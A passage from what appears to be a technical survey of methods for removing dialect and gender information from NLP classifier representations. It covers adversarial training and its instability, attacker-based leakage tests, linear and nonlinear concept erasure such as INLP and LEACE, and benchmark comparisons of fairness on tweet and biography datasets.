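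The same can happen with text. The made-up classifier from earlier, which has exact parity, labels half of each dialect's tweets happy on the skewed data, so its decisions give an attacker no information about dialect there. But among tweets that really are happy, it labels 60% of those in AAE and 90% of those in SAE as happy. If there are equal numbers of these tweets in each dialect, an attacker that guesses SAE whenever the label is happy and AAE whenever it isn't will be right 65% of the time.

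### A sound attacker test

1. **Choose the vector and freeze the model.** Test the version of the encoder that people will use, since leakage can change with further training. Take the vector that the task head receives, and also any other vector that will be stored or shared.

2. **Collect new texts with protected labels.** They should come from the population on which the classifier will run, and neither the encoder nor the adversary should have trained on them.

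3. **Split them by author.** Put all of an author's texts in the attacker's training, development or test set, so that it can't succeed by recognising a person. Liu and colleagues did this with patients. If the texts come from templates, keep each template in one set as well, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does with sentences that differ only in a demographic word.

4. **Balance the groups within each task label.** For sentiment and dialect, use equal numbers of happy AAE, happy SAE, sad AAE and sad SAE tweets in all three sets. Chance is then 50%, and predicting sentiment does not help the attacker.

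5. **Train several attackers.** Include a linear one, a network at least as large as the adversary, and another nonlinear type, each with several random seeds. Choose the strongest on the development set and report its accuracy on the test set. Choosing on the test set would exaggerate leakage.

6. **Test each task label separately.** Train and score attackers on the happy tweets alone, then on the sad ones. He and colleagues warn that an average over labels can hide one in which the attacker does well, and that even a result at chance may mean only that the attacker was too weak.

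7. **Run the same attackers on reference cases.** An encoder trained without an adversary shows how much adversarial training removed. A network trained directly on the texts to predict the attribute shows how much they reveal. Randomly shuffled group labels should bring the attacker to chance. If they don't, there is a mistake in the split or the scoring.

8. **Calculate the margin of error by resampling authors.** Liu and colleagues resampled whole patients for this reason. With 10,000 independent texts, a result of 50% has a margin of about one point.

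9. **Repeat the test on each new domain, with two attackers.** Apply the attacker from the source unchanged to find out whether its cues carry over. Then train another on labelled texts from the new domain, because only that one can detect group information that appears there for the first time.

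## Training experiments: instability and its remedies

Group information often survives adversarial training because the two networks never reach the equilibrium that the theory assumes. Zhang and colleagues called their method "hard to get right and often touchy" and warned that badly chosen settings make it diverge quickly. Their fairness proof assumes that both networks converge and that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the classifier's. They concede that the second condition rarely holds for neural networks.

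### How training fails

A model with two numbers shows why convergence is difficult. Let $e$ be the strength with which the representation encodes dialect, and $a$ the weight the adversary gives to that signal. When both are small, the adversary's loss is roughly $\log 2$ minus a multiple of $ae$. The adversary therefore tries to raise $ae$ and the encoder tries to lower it:

$$a \leftarrow a + \mu e, \qquad e \leftarrow e - \lambda\mu a$$

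If both updates happen at once, the quantity $e^2 + \lambda a^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \lambda\mu^2$ at every step, so the pair spirals away from $(0, 0)$, where the representation contains no dialect information. With $\mu = 0.1$, the quantity doubles in about 70 steps at $\lambda = 1$ and in about 14 at $\lambda = 5$. With alternating updates and a small learning rate, the pair circles $(0, 0)$ without getting closer. Real networks can still settle, because the task loss and the curvature of the adversary's loss may damp the motion.

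The circling also explains how an encoder can make its adversary fail without removing dialect information. When $e$ reaches zero, $a$ usually hasn't, so the encoder continues past zero and encodes dialect with the opposite sign. The adversary, still using its old weights, then predicts the wrong dialect. Its accuracy averages about 50% over many steps, although a new attacker could recover the dialect from the representation at almost any step.

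This failure looks much like success in a training curve. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy dropped early and then fluctuated around 50% for the rest of training. An attacker using an encoder from this kind of run still predicted the protected attribute with 56.0% accuracy.

An extra classifier can reveal the problem during training if its gradient never reaches the encoder. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) used one on a task where the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The aim was to remove a shortcut rather than a protected attribute. People who write contradicting hypotheses often use words such as "no" and "never", so a model that reads only the hypothesis can be right 67% of the time,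 compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. After training with one adversary, the extra classifier could still predict the label from the hypothesis alone with 58% accuracy. New classifiers trained on the frozen representations reached 62%, compared with 66% when there had been no adversary.

A weak adversary causes a different failure. In the two-number model, the encoder's step is $-\lambda\mu a$, so an adversary that has learned nothing ($a = 0$) has no effect on the encoder. The adversary's loss stays near $\log 2$ from the first epoch, and task accuracy follows the same curve as in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues guarded against one version of this. Their adversary multiplies the classifier's score by an adjustable number, which they kept at 1 or above. At zero, the adversary's predictions would not depend on the score, and the number might stay stuck there.

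Too large a $\lambda$ can destroy the task features. A constant representation leaves any adversary at chance, and for a large enough $\lambda$ it also minimizes the training objective $L_y - \lambda L_z$, where $L_y$ is the task loss and $L_z$ is the adversary's loss. On the Moji tweets with their 80/20 skew, an encoder that outputs only the correct sentiment has a task loss of 0 and an adversary's loss of 0.500, for a total of $-0.5\lambda$. A constant representation has 0.693 for both losses, for a total of $0.693 - 0.693\lambda$, which is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.6. If the encoder's sentiment signal is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to about 2.9. When training collapses to a constant representation, task accuracy is at chance and both losses are near $\log 2$.

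This calculation can't explain why Elazar and Goldberg's classifier also collapsed on balanced tweets at $\lambda = 5$. When sentiment and dialect are independent in the training data, as they are in the balanced tweets, representing sentiment doesn't help the adversary, so a constant representation never has the lower total. Instability is the more likely cause of this collapse, perhaps together with words that indicate both sentiment and dialect.

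### Larger adversaries, larger weights and more adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways: more hidden units, a larger $\lambda$, and several adversaries with different starting weights. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, in percent, for some of their settings. The standard adversary has 300 hidden units and $\lambda = 1$. The dialect columns are for the sentiment task, and the other two columns are for predicting mentions.

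| Setting | Dialect, balanced | Dialect, 80/20 skew | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Standard adversary | 56.0 | 60.6 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| 500 hidden units | 56.7 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| 8,000 hidden units | 57.1 | 68.7 | 55.4 | 59.8 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 56.8 | 65.5 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 57.4 | 68.2 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | failed | failed | 56.5 | 53.2 |
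| 2 adversaries | 57.4 | 70.8 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| 5 adversaries | 54.8 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

No setting was best in every case. At $\lambda = 5$, sentiment accuracy was 50% on both versions of the dialect data, but this value gave the lowest leakage for age. An adversary with 8,000 units helped with gender but not with age. Five adversaries gave the lowest leakage in three of the four columns, but on the skewed tweets they cut sentiment accuracy to 71.5%, from 76.8% with the standard adversary. Combining the remedies, such as by using ensembles of larger adversaries, brought no further improvement.

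Much of the variation may be noise. Elazar and Goldberg give one figure per setting, with no measure of spread, and the figures don't rise or fall steadily as the settings change. On the skewed tweets, leakage is 65.5% at $\lambda = 0.5$, 60.6% at 1, 68.2% at 1.5 and 62.1% at 2. This pattern is easier to explain by differences between runs than by an effect of $\lambda$.

Ensembles of adversaries were also unstable. With five adversaries, task accuracy did not rise above chance until the sixth epoch, so a developer who stopped earlier would have mistaken a slow start for a collapse. With ten, the classifier never learned the main task.

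Elazar and Goldberg added up the adversaries' losses, which probably contributed to the instability, since ten adversaries could push the encoder up to ten times as hard as one. Stacey and colleagues averaged the losses and trained with 20 adversaries without trouble. They weighted the task loss by $1-\lambda$ and the average adversary loss by $\lambda$. A single adversary reduced the bias at $\lambda = 0.9$ and above, where its loss counted at least nine times as much as the task loss, but accuracy on the main task fell sharply. With 20 adversaries, task accuracy held up even at $\lambda = 0.999$. The two studies used different tasks and encoders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

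Stacey and colleagues also found that longer vectors need more adversaries. After training, they froze the representations, trained 20 new linear classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis, and reported the highest accuracy:

| Training | Length 256 | Length 512 | Length 1,024 | Length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One adversary | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
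| 5 adversaries | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 adversaries | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 adversaries | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

They repeated the comparison of one and five adversaries with ten random seeds. The gain was significant at every length except 256.

These classifiers and the adversaries were all linear, and the ensemble had mostly hidden the shortcut from linear classifiers alone. A nonlinear classifier used to recover the shortcut from vectors of length 2,048 scored 66% after training against ten linear adversaries, as high as the linear classifiers had scored without any adversary. Nonlinear adversaries reduced this only to 62%. At length 512, with five adversaries, the nonlinear classifier scored 66% when the adversaries were linear and 60% when they were nonlinear.

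### Orthogonal adversaries

Adversaries that differ only in their starting weights may all learn the same clue. Han and colleagues (2021) therefore added a penalty for overlap between them. Each adversary turns the classifier's representation into a hidden vector of its own before predicting dialect. Over a batch of tweets, adversary $i$ produces a matrix $H_i$, with a row for each tweet and a column for each hidden unit. The penalty, called the difference loss, is

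$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \ne j} \left\lVert H_i^{\top} H_j \right\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of $H_i^{\top} H_j$ compares a unit in one adversary with a unit in another. If both units output $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ on four tweets, the entry is 4 and adds 16 to the sum. If the second unit outputs $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ instead, the entry is 0. Lowering the penalty therefore pushes the adversaries towards different clues, and the encoder has to defeat all of them.

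The penalty is also zero if the hidden vectors shrink to zero, which would make the adversaries useless. Han and colleagues saw signs of this when $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ was too large. The adversaries underfitted, accuracy fell and the gaps between dialects widened. They searched values from $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$ and chose $10^{3.7}$, about 5,000.

The experiment used the Moji tweets and the frozen DeepMoji encoder with two trainable layers on top. Both ensembles averaged the losses of three adversaries. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds, in percentage points. The gap on sad tweets is the difference between the dialects in accuracy on those tweets. Leakage is the accuracy of a linear attacker on the last hidden layer.

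| Training | Accuracy | TPR gap | Gap on sad tweets | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 | 85.6 ± 0.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 | 84.3 ± 1.0 |
| Plain ensemble | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 | 85.3 ± 0.5 |
| Orthogonal adversaries | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 | 84.5 ± 0.5 |

Ordinary training gives almost the same TPR gap on every run, whereas the gap with one adversary has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The plain ensemble is not measurably better than a single adversary. Orthogonal adversaries reduce the TPR gap by a further 4.6 points, about 3.4 times the standard error of the difference, and halve the spread. That improvement is very likely real on this dataset, although the method had an extra setting to tune.

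The remaining bias is large, with a gap of 24.7 points on the sad tweets and no meaningful reduction in leakage. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three made little difference. This agrees with Stacey and colleagues' results for short vectors, where extra adversaries soon stopped helping.

Han and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for a single adversary, averaging over ten runs at each value. From 0.01 to about 1, both gaps shrank steadily and accuracy rose for both dialects. From about 16 upwards, the classifier became more biased again. They don't explain the reversal. The debiasing may have overshot, since a classifier that reaches parity on skewed data has a TPR gap in the opposite direction. Such a large $\lambda$ may also have made training unstable. The sign of the gap would help to distinguish these explanations, because overshoot would leave SAE with the higher TPR.

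### Projection and closed-form erasure

Several methods avoid the contest between two networks by editing the vectors of an encoder that has finished training. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), the method that *Null It Out* introduced, trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute and then removes the direction it used. If the classifier's weight vector is $w$, each representation $v$ becomes

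$$v' = v - \frac{w^{\top} v}{w^{\top} w}\, w$$

For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (2, 1)$, then $w^{\top}v = 2$ and $v' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which this classifier scores as zero. Another linear classifier may still find the attribute along a different direction, so the procedure repeats until a newly trained classifier does no better than chance. Each step is an ordinary training problem with a fixed target, so the training cannot oscillate.

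INLP protects only against linear attackers, and its repeated projections discard much of the vector. Han and colleagues (2021) ran it on the same tweets. It reduced linear leakage to 66.6%, compared with 84.3% for one adversary, but it left a TPR gap of 25.1 points, wider than the adversary's, and cut accuracy to 68.5%. Which method a developer would choose therefore depends on whether they judge by leakage or by the TPR gap. The comparison slightly favours the adversarial classifier because it had two trainable layers, while INLP worked directly on DeepMoji's fixed vectors.

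*LEACE* (2023) showed that the repetition is unnecessary. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every group has the same average vector. With two groups, let $\delta$ be the difference between their average vectors, $m$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors. The smallest edit that makes the averages equal is

$$v' = v - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v - m)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

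The fraction equals 1 for the difference between the two averages, so the edit cancels that difference exactly. A computer can evaluate the formula directly, without seeds, $\lambda$ or a training curve. The advantage is largest for attributes with many values. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, while INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds and a classifier could still predict part of speech with accuracy above the majority rate.

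On the biographies, LEACE reduced the root-mean-square TPR gap between men and women from 19.8 to 8.4 points, and occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, refitting the occupation classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 15.8 points, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This matters for anyone who shares edited vectors, because other people will probably train new classifiers on them.

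Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce a successor, SPLICE, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It tries to preserve more of the task information by making the groups' averages equal while leaving the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. They also prove that if someone refits a linear classifier without regularisation, SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions, because both delete the same direction. The choice between them matters when the classifier stays fixed or when its training includes regularisation.

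Equal averages can themselves be the wrong target on skewed data. He and colleagues prove that if the task label and the attribute are associated, no edit can both keep a linear task signal and equalise the groups' averages overall and within each label. Consider the Moji tweets again, and suppose that happy tweets score $d$ higher than sad ones in both dialects. With 80% happy tweets in AAE and 20% in SAE, the two dialects' average scores are equal only if

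$$s_{\text{AAE}} + 0.8d = s_{\text{SAE}} + 0.2d$$

where $s$ is the average score of the sad tweets in each dialect. AAE tweets must then score $0.6d$ lower than SAE tweets with the same sentiment. LEACE would create this difference even if the original scores had treated the dialects equally.

Task-conditional LEACE, a variant by He and colleagues, equalises the averages within each task label instead. Fitting it requires examples labelled for both the task and the protected attribute, but the same formula then applies to every vector, and neither label is needed. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was similar. He and colleagues tested it only on images.

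These guarantees hold exactly only on the data used to fit the edit. On new texts from the same population, the remaining squared difference between the averages grows roughly with the number of dimensions in the vector divided by the number of fitting examples. For BERT's 768 dimensions, this ratio is 0.008 with 100,000 examples and 0.77 with 1,000. A new population can also have a different $\delta$.

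The larger weakness is that equal averages don't stop nonlinear attackers. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can protect against all of them without damaging the vectors, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Penalties on nonlinear dependence

A stronger approach is to make the groups' whole distributions alike, using a penalty that a program can calculate directly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection called LEOPARD that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. For AAE vectors $u, u'$ and SAE vectors $v, v'$,

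$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v), \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD is therefore positive when tweets are more similar within a dialect than across dialects, and zero only when the two dialects' distributions are the same. A small measured value doesn't guarantee that the two distributions have equal averages, so one version applies LEACE first.

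LEOPARD still edits the vectors with a projection, so it can only delete directions. It works well if the attribute occupies a limited part of the space, and the developer must choose how many dimensions to keep. Leteno and colleagues use a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance for a related purpose.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, can bend the space as well as project it. It trains a network to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for $n$ texts is

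$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(K C L C)$$

$K$ contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, $L$ contains the similarity of their group labels, and $C$ subtracts averages. HSIC is high when similar vectors tend to belong to the same group. It can also be interpreted as a search over smooth functions for those that best reveal the group. The formula gives the exact result of that search, so it can replace the adversary, which can lag behind the model during training.

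Akbari and colleagues' nonlinear attackers did little better than chance on vectors edited this way, but the editing also lowers accuracy on the intended task. Simai and colleagues report that when Obliviator had reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from BERT's biography vectors to about 56%, occupation accuracy was 56% without occupation labels in the erasure step and 61% with them. The loss of accuracy also grew as Akbari and colleagues skewed the tweets more heavily, partly because a skewed sample misrepresents how strongly the vectors and the dialects depend on each other.

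Information theory suggests a way to keep more of the useful content. Because an encoder computes $v$ from the input $x$ alone, the information that $v$ contains about the group $z$ satisfies

$$I(v;z) = I(v;x) + H(x \mid v, z) - H(x \mid z)$$

The last term depends only on the data, so a developer can lower $I(v;z)$ by reducing the first two. Compressing the representation reduces the first, and training a decoder at the same time to reconstruct the input from $v$ and the group label reduces the second. Because the decoder is given the group label, $v$ doesn't need to contain it, and compression tends to remove it.

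With a noisy encoder, the first two terms have computable upper bounds. A poor decoder makes the leakage estimate too high, whereas a poor adversary makes it too low. However, the penalty gives no absolute figure for leakage, because $H(x \mid z)$ is unknown for real text, and heavy compression also discards task information.

Simai and colleagues keep the reconstruction and replace the compression with HSIC:

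$$L = \lVert x - d(v, z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(v, z)$$

Here $x$ is the pretrained vector and $d$ is the decoder. With BERT, this kept occupation accuracy at about 74% at the same 56% gender accuracy, without using occupation labels. LEOPARD and the other methods in the comparison lost more occupation accuracy or left more gender information.

They prove that an encoder with perfect reconstruction and perfect independence removes information about the group and nothing else. Training doesn't guarantee that an encoder meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the group, which is false for the biographies, where occupation correlates with gender. In simulations, small violations of this assumption caused small losses.

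MMD and HSIC give a steadier training signal than an adversary does, but the result depends on the similarity function and its width $\sigma$. *LEACE* cites earlier kernel methods whose protection against one similarity function did not carry over to others. These methods therefore need testing with an independent attacker as much as adversarial training does.

### Tuning and reporting

The useful values of $\lambda$ span several orders of magnitude, so a developer should search on a logarithmic scale, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and so on up to 30. Elazar and Goldberg's range of 0.5 to 5 covers a single factor of ten. A good search includes a value that barely changes the classifier and one that damages it. If the best value is at the edge, the range was too narrow. For an ensemble, averaging the adversaries' losses keeps the meaning of $\lambda$ roughly constant as the number of adversaries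 changes.

Researchers should train each setting with several random seeds. Based on Han and colleagues' (2021) figures, and assuming roughly normal variation, comparing one run of each method would rank a single adversary ahead of orthogonal adversaries about one time in seven. The average TPR gaps of the single adversary and the plain ensemble differ by one point, so distinguishing them would take more than 100 runs of each. Papers should report the standard deviation as well as the mean, and include the runs that collapsed, since leaving them out makes a method look more reliable than it is. A developer who will deploy only one of these classifiers should also measure its error rates, because they may differ from the method's average.

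Researchers should fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they look at the test results. Han and colleagues (2021) chose the $\lambda$ with the highest task accuracy, which worked because accuracy and fairness improved together over much of their range. On skewed development data, the same rule would favour a biased classifier. Han and colleagues (2022) chose the fairest model that lost no more than about 5% in accuracy, which makes the compromise explicit. The adversary's accuracy is not a suitable criterion.

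Choosing a checkpoint for its small gap in true positive rate (TPR) also makes the model look fairer than it is. With 2,000 happy tweets in each dialect and a TPR near 75%, sampling error alone gives the gap a standard error of about 1.4 points. The smallest gap among 60 checkpoints will partly reflect luck, so the reported figure has to come from texts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

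## Benchmark comparisons: does the classifier become fairer on the same data?

When training and test texts come from the same collection, adversarial training usually makes a classifier's error rates more equal across groups. Leteno and colleagues compare it with about a dozen other methods on the Moji tweets and Bias in Bios. They took most of the figures from *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022). Those experiments used an open-source library with 14 de-biasing methods, described in *fairlib* (Han, Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022).

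In the later comparison, Leteno and colleagues wrongly label the main adversarial results as coming from a fine-tuned BERT. Shen and colleagues froze the pretrained encoder and trained two layers on top of it, and for the tweets that encoder was DeepMoji, not BERT. The label "Adversarial" also refers to a method that uses three adversaries with the orthogonality penalty.

### How the scores work

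Both papers report fairness as 100 minus the root-mean-square gap in true positive rate (TPR) over all labels. The made-up sentiment classifier from the first worked example has gaps of 32 points on happy tweets and 48 on sad ones. Their root mean square is 40.8, so its fairness is 59.2.

With 28 occupations, a high score can hide a severe problem in one of them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show that most ways of combining the gaps are versions of one formula:

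$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y} |\text{gap}_y|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose 27 occupations have no gap and one has a gap of 50 points. The ordinary average ($p = 1$) gives a fairness of 98.2, the root mean square ($p = 2$) gives 90.6, and the largest gap ($p = \infty$) gives 50.

The score also gives a rare occupation as much weight as a common one. The training set has only 88 female rappers, so a test set with the same proportions has about 34. If the classifier recognises 70% of them, that rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points from sampling alone.

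To combine accuracy and fairness in one number, researchers often use the distance to the optimum (DTO), where lower is better:

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(100-\text{accuracy})^2 + (100-\text{fairness})^2}$$

DTO gives more weight to whichever score, accuracy or fairness, is further from 100. For a classifier with 81.9% accuracy and a fairness of 90.6, one more point of accuracy lowers DTO by 0.88, while one more point of fairness lowers it by 0.44.

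Leteno and colleagues measure each method's distance from the best accuracy and best fairness among the methods they compare, instead of from 100 for both. This can reverse a ranking. On the biographies, the DAFair method has 83.7% accuracy and a fairness of 86.4, while a method that penalises differences in loss between groups has 81.7% and 88.4. DAFair is closer to (100, 100), at a distance of 21.2 compared with 21.7, but further from Leteno and colleagues' reference point, at 4.4 compared with 3.1.

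### Results on tweets and biographies

The table gives averages in percent, mostly over five runs. The figures for balanced training alone come from *fairlib*, those for the Wasserstein penalty from Leteno and colleagues, and the rest from Shen and colleagues.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji leakage | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
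| Adversarial | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Null-space projection | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Balanced training | 75.4 | 87.8 | – | 83.8 | 90.5 | – |
| Gating with balanced training | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Fair batch selection | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
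| Wasserstein penalty | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.5 |

On the tweets, adversarial training reduces the combined TPR gap from 38.8 points to 9.6. Accuracy rises too, because the test set lacks the link between dialect and sentiment that skews the training set. On the biographies, the gap falls from 14.9 points to 9.4, and accuracy drops by 0.4 points. The standard deviation of fairness between runs on the biographies was less than one point, so chance does not explain the improvement.

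Balanced training resamples or reweights the training data so that the groups are equally common within each label, without changing the network. On the biographies, it is as fair as adversarial training and about two points more accurate, but on the tweets it is 2.6 points less fair. Both methods need group labels during training, so a developer who has them for the whole training set should probably try balancing first.

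Gating gives the network the group label as an input and adds a component that depends on the group. Combined with balanced training, it has the best DTO of these methods on the tweets, but on the biographies it does no better than balancing alone. Gating also needs each person's group at prediction time, which a company may not know.

Extra adversaries add little after careful tuning. In *fairlib*, a single adversary reached a fairness score of 89.3 on the tweets and 90.7 on the biographies. Orthogonal adversaries that also received the true label reached 90.9 on the tweets and 89.0 on the biographies.

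Tuning itself matters more. Leteno and colleagues list a second adversarial result on the tweets, with 74.5% accuracy and a fairness score of 81.5. That score matches the gaps that Han and colleagues (2021) originally measured for orthogonal adversaries, 8.4 points on happy tweets and 24.7 on sad ones, which combine to about 18.5 (100 minus 81.5). The same method later reached a fairness score of 90.4, also with a frozen encoder. *fairlib* attributes such improvements to better tuning and model selection. A lead of a few points over figures copied from an older paper is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

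### Why leakage and fairness diverge

Gating reaches a fairness score of about 90 on both datasets, even though an attacker recovers the group every time. The first contrastive method leaks the least on both datasets, but on the biographies it is slightly less fair than ordinary training.

Gating leaks group information completely by design, since the group is one of its inputs. Balanced training stops the group from predicting the label, so training does little to push the network towards favouring one group. Without balancing, gating makes the classifier much less fair; *Balancing out Bias* (2021) reports that gating alone produced a gap of 65 points on the tweets.

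The contrastive method works on the distances between representations. For text $i$, let $P(i)$ be the other texts in the batch that share its label, and let $\tau$ be a number that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h_p/\tau)}{\sum_{q \ne i} \exp(h_i \cdot h_q/\tau)}$$

Lowering this loss pulls texts with the same label together. Shen and colleagues subtract a second copy of the loss, in which $P(i)$ contains texts from the same group, so that training mixes the groups.

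Suppose a batch has four other tweets, two of them in the same dialect as tweet $i$. If $h_i \cdot h_q/\tau$ is 2 for those two and 0 for the others, the group loss for tweet $i$ is 0.82. If all four are equally close, the loss is 1.39. Training hides the dialect by raising the loss towards 1.39. Raising it much further would reveal the dialect again, because tweets in the same dialect would be unusually far apart.

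The method needs no adversary and leaves attackers with 54.2% accuracy on the tweets. Shen and colleagues suspect that it does badly on the biographies because there are 28 labels. They tested this on subsets, starting with nurses and surgeons and adding occupations two at a time. The contrastive methods had one of the best DTO scores with two occupations and the worst with eight. This supports their explanation, though the test set changed along with the number of occupations. Tuning may also contribute, because the weight selected by DTO for the contrastive losses was about 0.0001 on the biographies, compared with 0.02 on the tweets.

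An attacker can use group information that does not affect the task head's decision. For the tweets, a linear task head bases its decision on a single weighted sum of the 300 numbers in the last hidden layer. Conversely, a method can remove most of the group information but leave the part that the task head uses.

The theoretical guarantee doesn't help at these levels of leakage. If two groups are equally common and no attacker can identify the group with more than 76.3% accuracy, the parity gap can still be as large as 52.6 points. The contrastive method's 54.2% on the tweets would limit the parity gap to 8.4 points if no better attacker exists, but it would not limit the TPR gap, which was measured at 11.9 points.

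Much of the gender leakage in the biographies probably comes from explicit words such as "she", which the version used by Leteno and colleagues almost certainly keeps. They trained a gender predictor on 1% of the biographies, and it was right 99% of the time. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test, which left out names, pronouns and titles, accuracy was 68.2%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that fair representations do not imply fair decisions, contrary to a common assumption behind adversarial de-biasing. Across methods, they found a correlation between representation fairness and decision fairness of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. On the biographies, then, representations with less group information tended to go with less fair decisions.

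These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on only five runs of each of eight methods. To give each family of methods equal weight, Shen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to its results and drew 20,000 artificial points from it. The correlations also depend on which methods were included, because gating leaks by design and the contrastive methods are designed to prevent leakage.

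Results within a single method are better evidence that reducing leakage need not make a classifier fairer. When Leteno and colleagues raised the weight of their Wasserstein penalty from 1 to 100 on the biographies, leakage fell from 96.7% to 77.7%, but fairness also fell, from 89.0 to 87.9. Leakage also varied much more than fairness across repeated adversarial runs on the same data, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 0.5 points respectively.

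*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) draws a similar distinction for pretrained language models. A model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of how equally well it performs for those groups.

### Newer embeddings and prompted language models

Leteno and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with vectors from the Mistral-based SFR-Embedding-2_R. They couldn't do this for the tweets, because they had only the DeepMoji vectors and not the texts.

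| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 ± 0.1 | 86.1 ± 0.4 | 97.9 ± 0.4 |
| Adversarial | 84.8 ± 0.7 | 90.3 ± 0.4 | 89.1 ± 8.0 |
| Adversarial with balanced training | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 91.4 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 6.1 |
| Gating | 85.3 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Gating with balanced training | 84.4 ± 0.1 | 92.7 ± 0.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 85.2 ± 0.0 | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.4 |

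With ordinary training, the newer vectors raise accuracy by about three points but fairness by only one. The adversary still adds 4.2 points of fairness, compared with 5.5 on BERT. Gating with balanced training is the fairest method on these vectors, but it again leaks almost all the information about the protected attribute. The experiment doesn't test balanced training alone, so it can't show how much of the fairness comes from gating.

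Prompting a language model to classify texts, without training it on the task, doesn't avoid the bias. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) gave biographies to Llama-3.1-8B and varied the first names. With masculine names, the model's true positive rate (TPR) was higher for pastors, a mostly male occupation, and lower for dietitians, a mostly female one.

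*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 30,000 biographies. It measures bias by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between men's and women's shares of each predicted occupation. This is a parity measure, so a model can score as fair because its predictions are poor. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 13.3 points and an accuracy of 28.7%. Because the men and women in this dataset have different occupations, a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23 points if the test data have the same proportions as the training data. These gaps are therefore not comparable with the fairness scores above.

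In hate-speech detection, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared fine-tuned classifiers with a language model prompted to be fair. Over three sets of groups, the prompted model was 66.5%, 75.2% and 73.9% accurate, while RoBERTa, fine-tuned on data balanced by group and class, reached 79.4%, 89.2% and 87.9%. The prompted model also had larger disparities in false positive rate in all three cases, but smaller disparities in false negative rate in two.

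### How the selection rule changes the ranking

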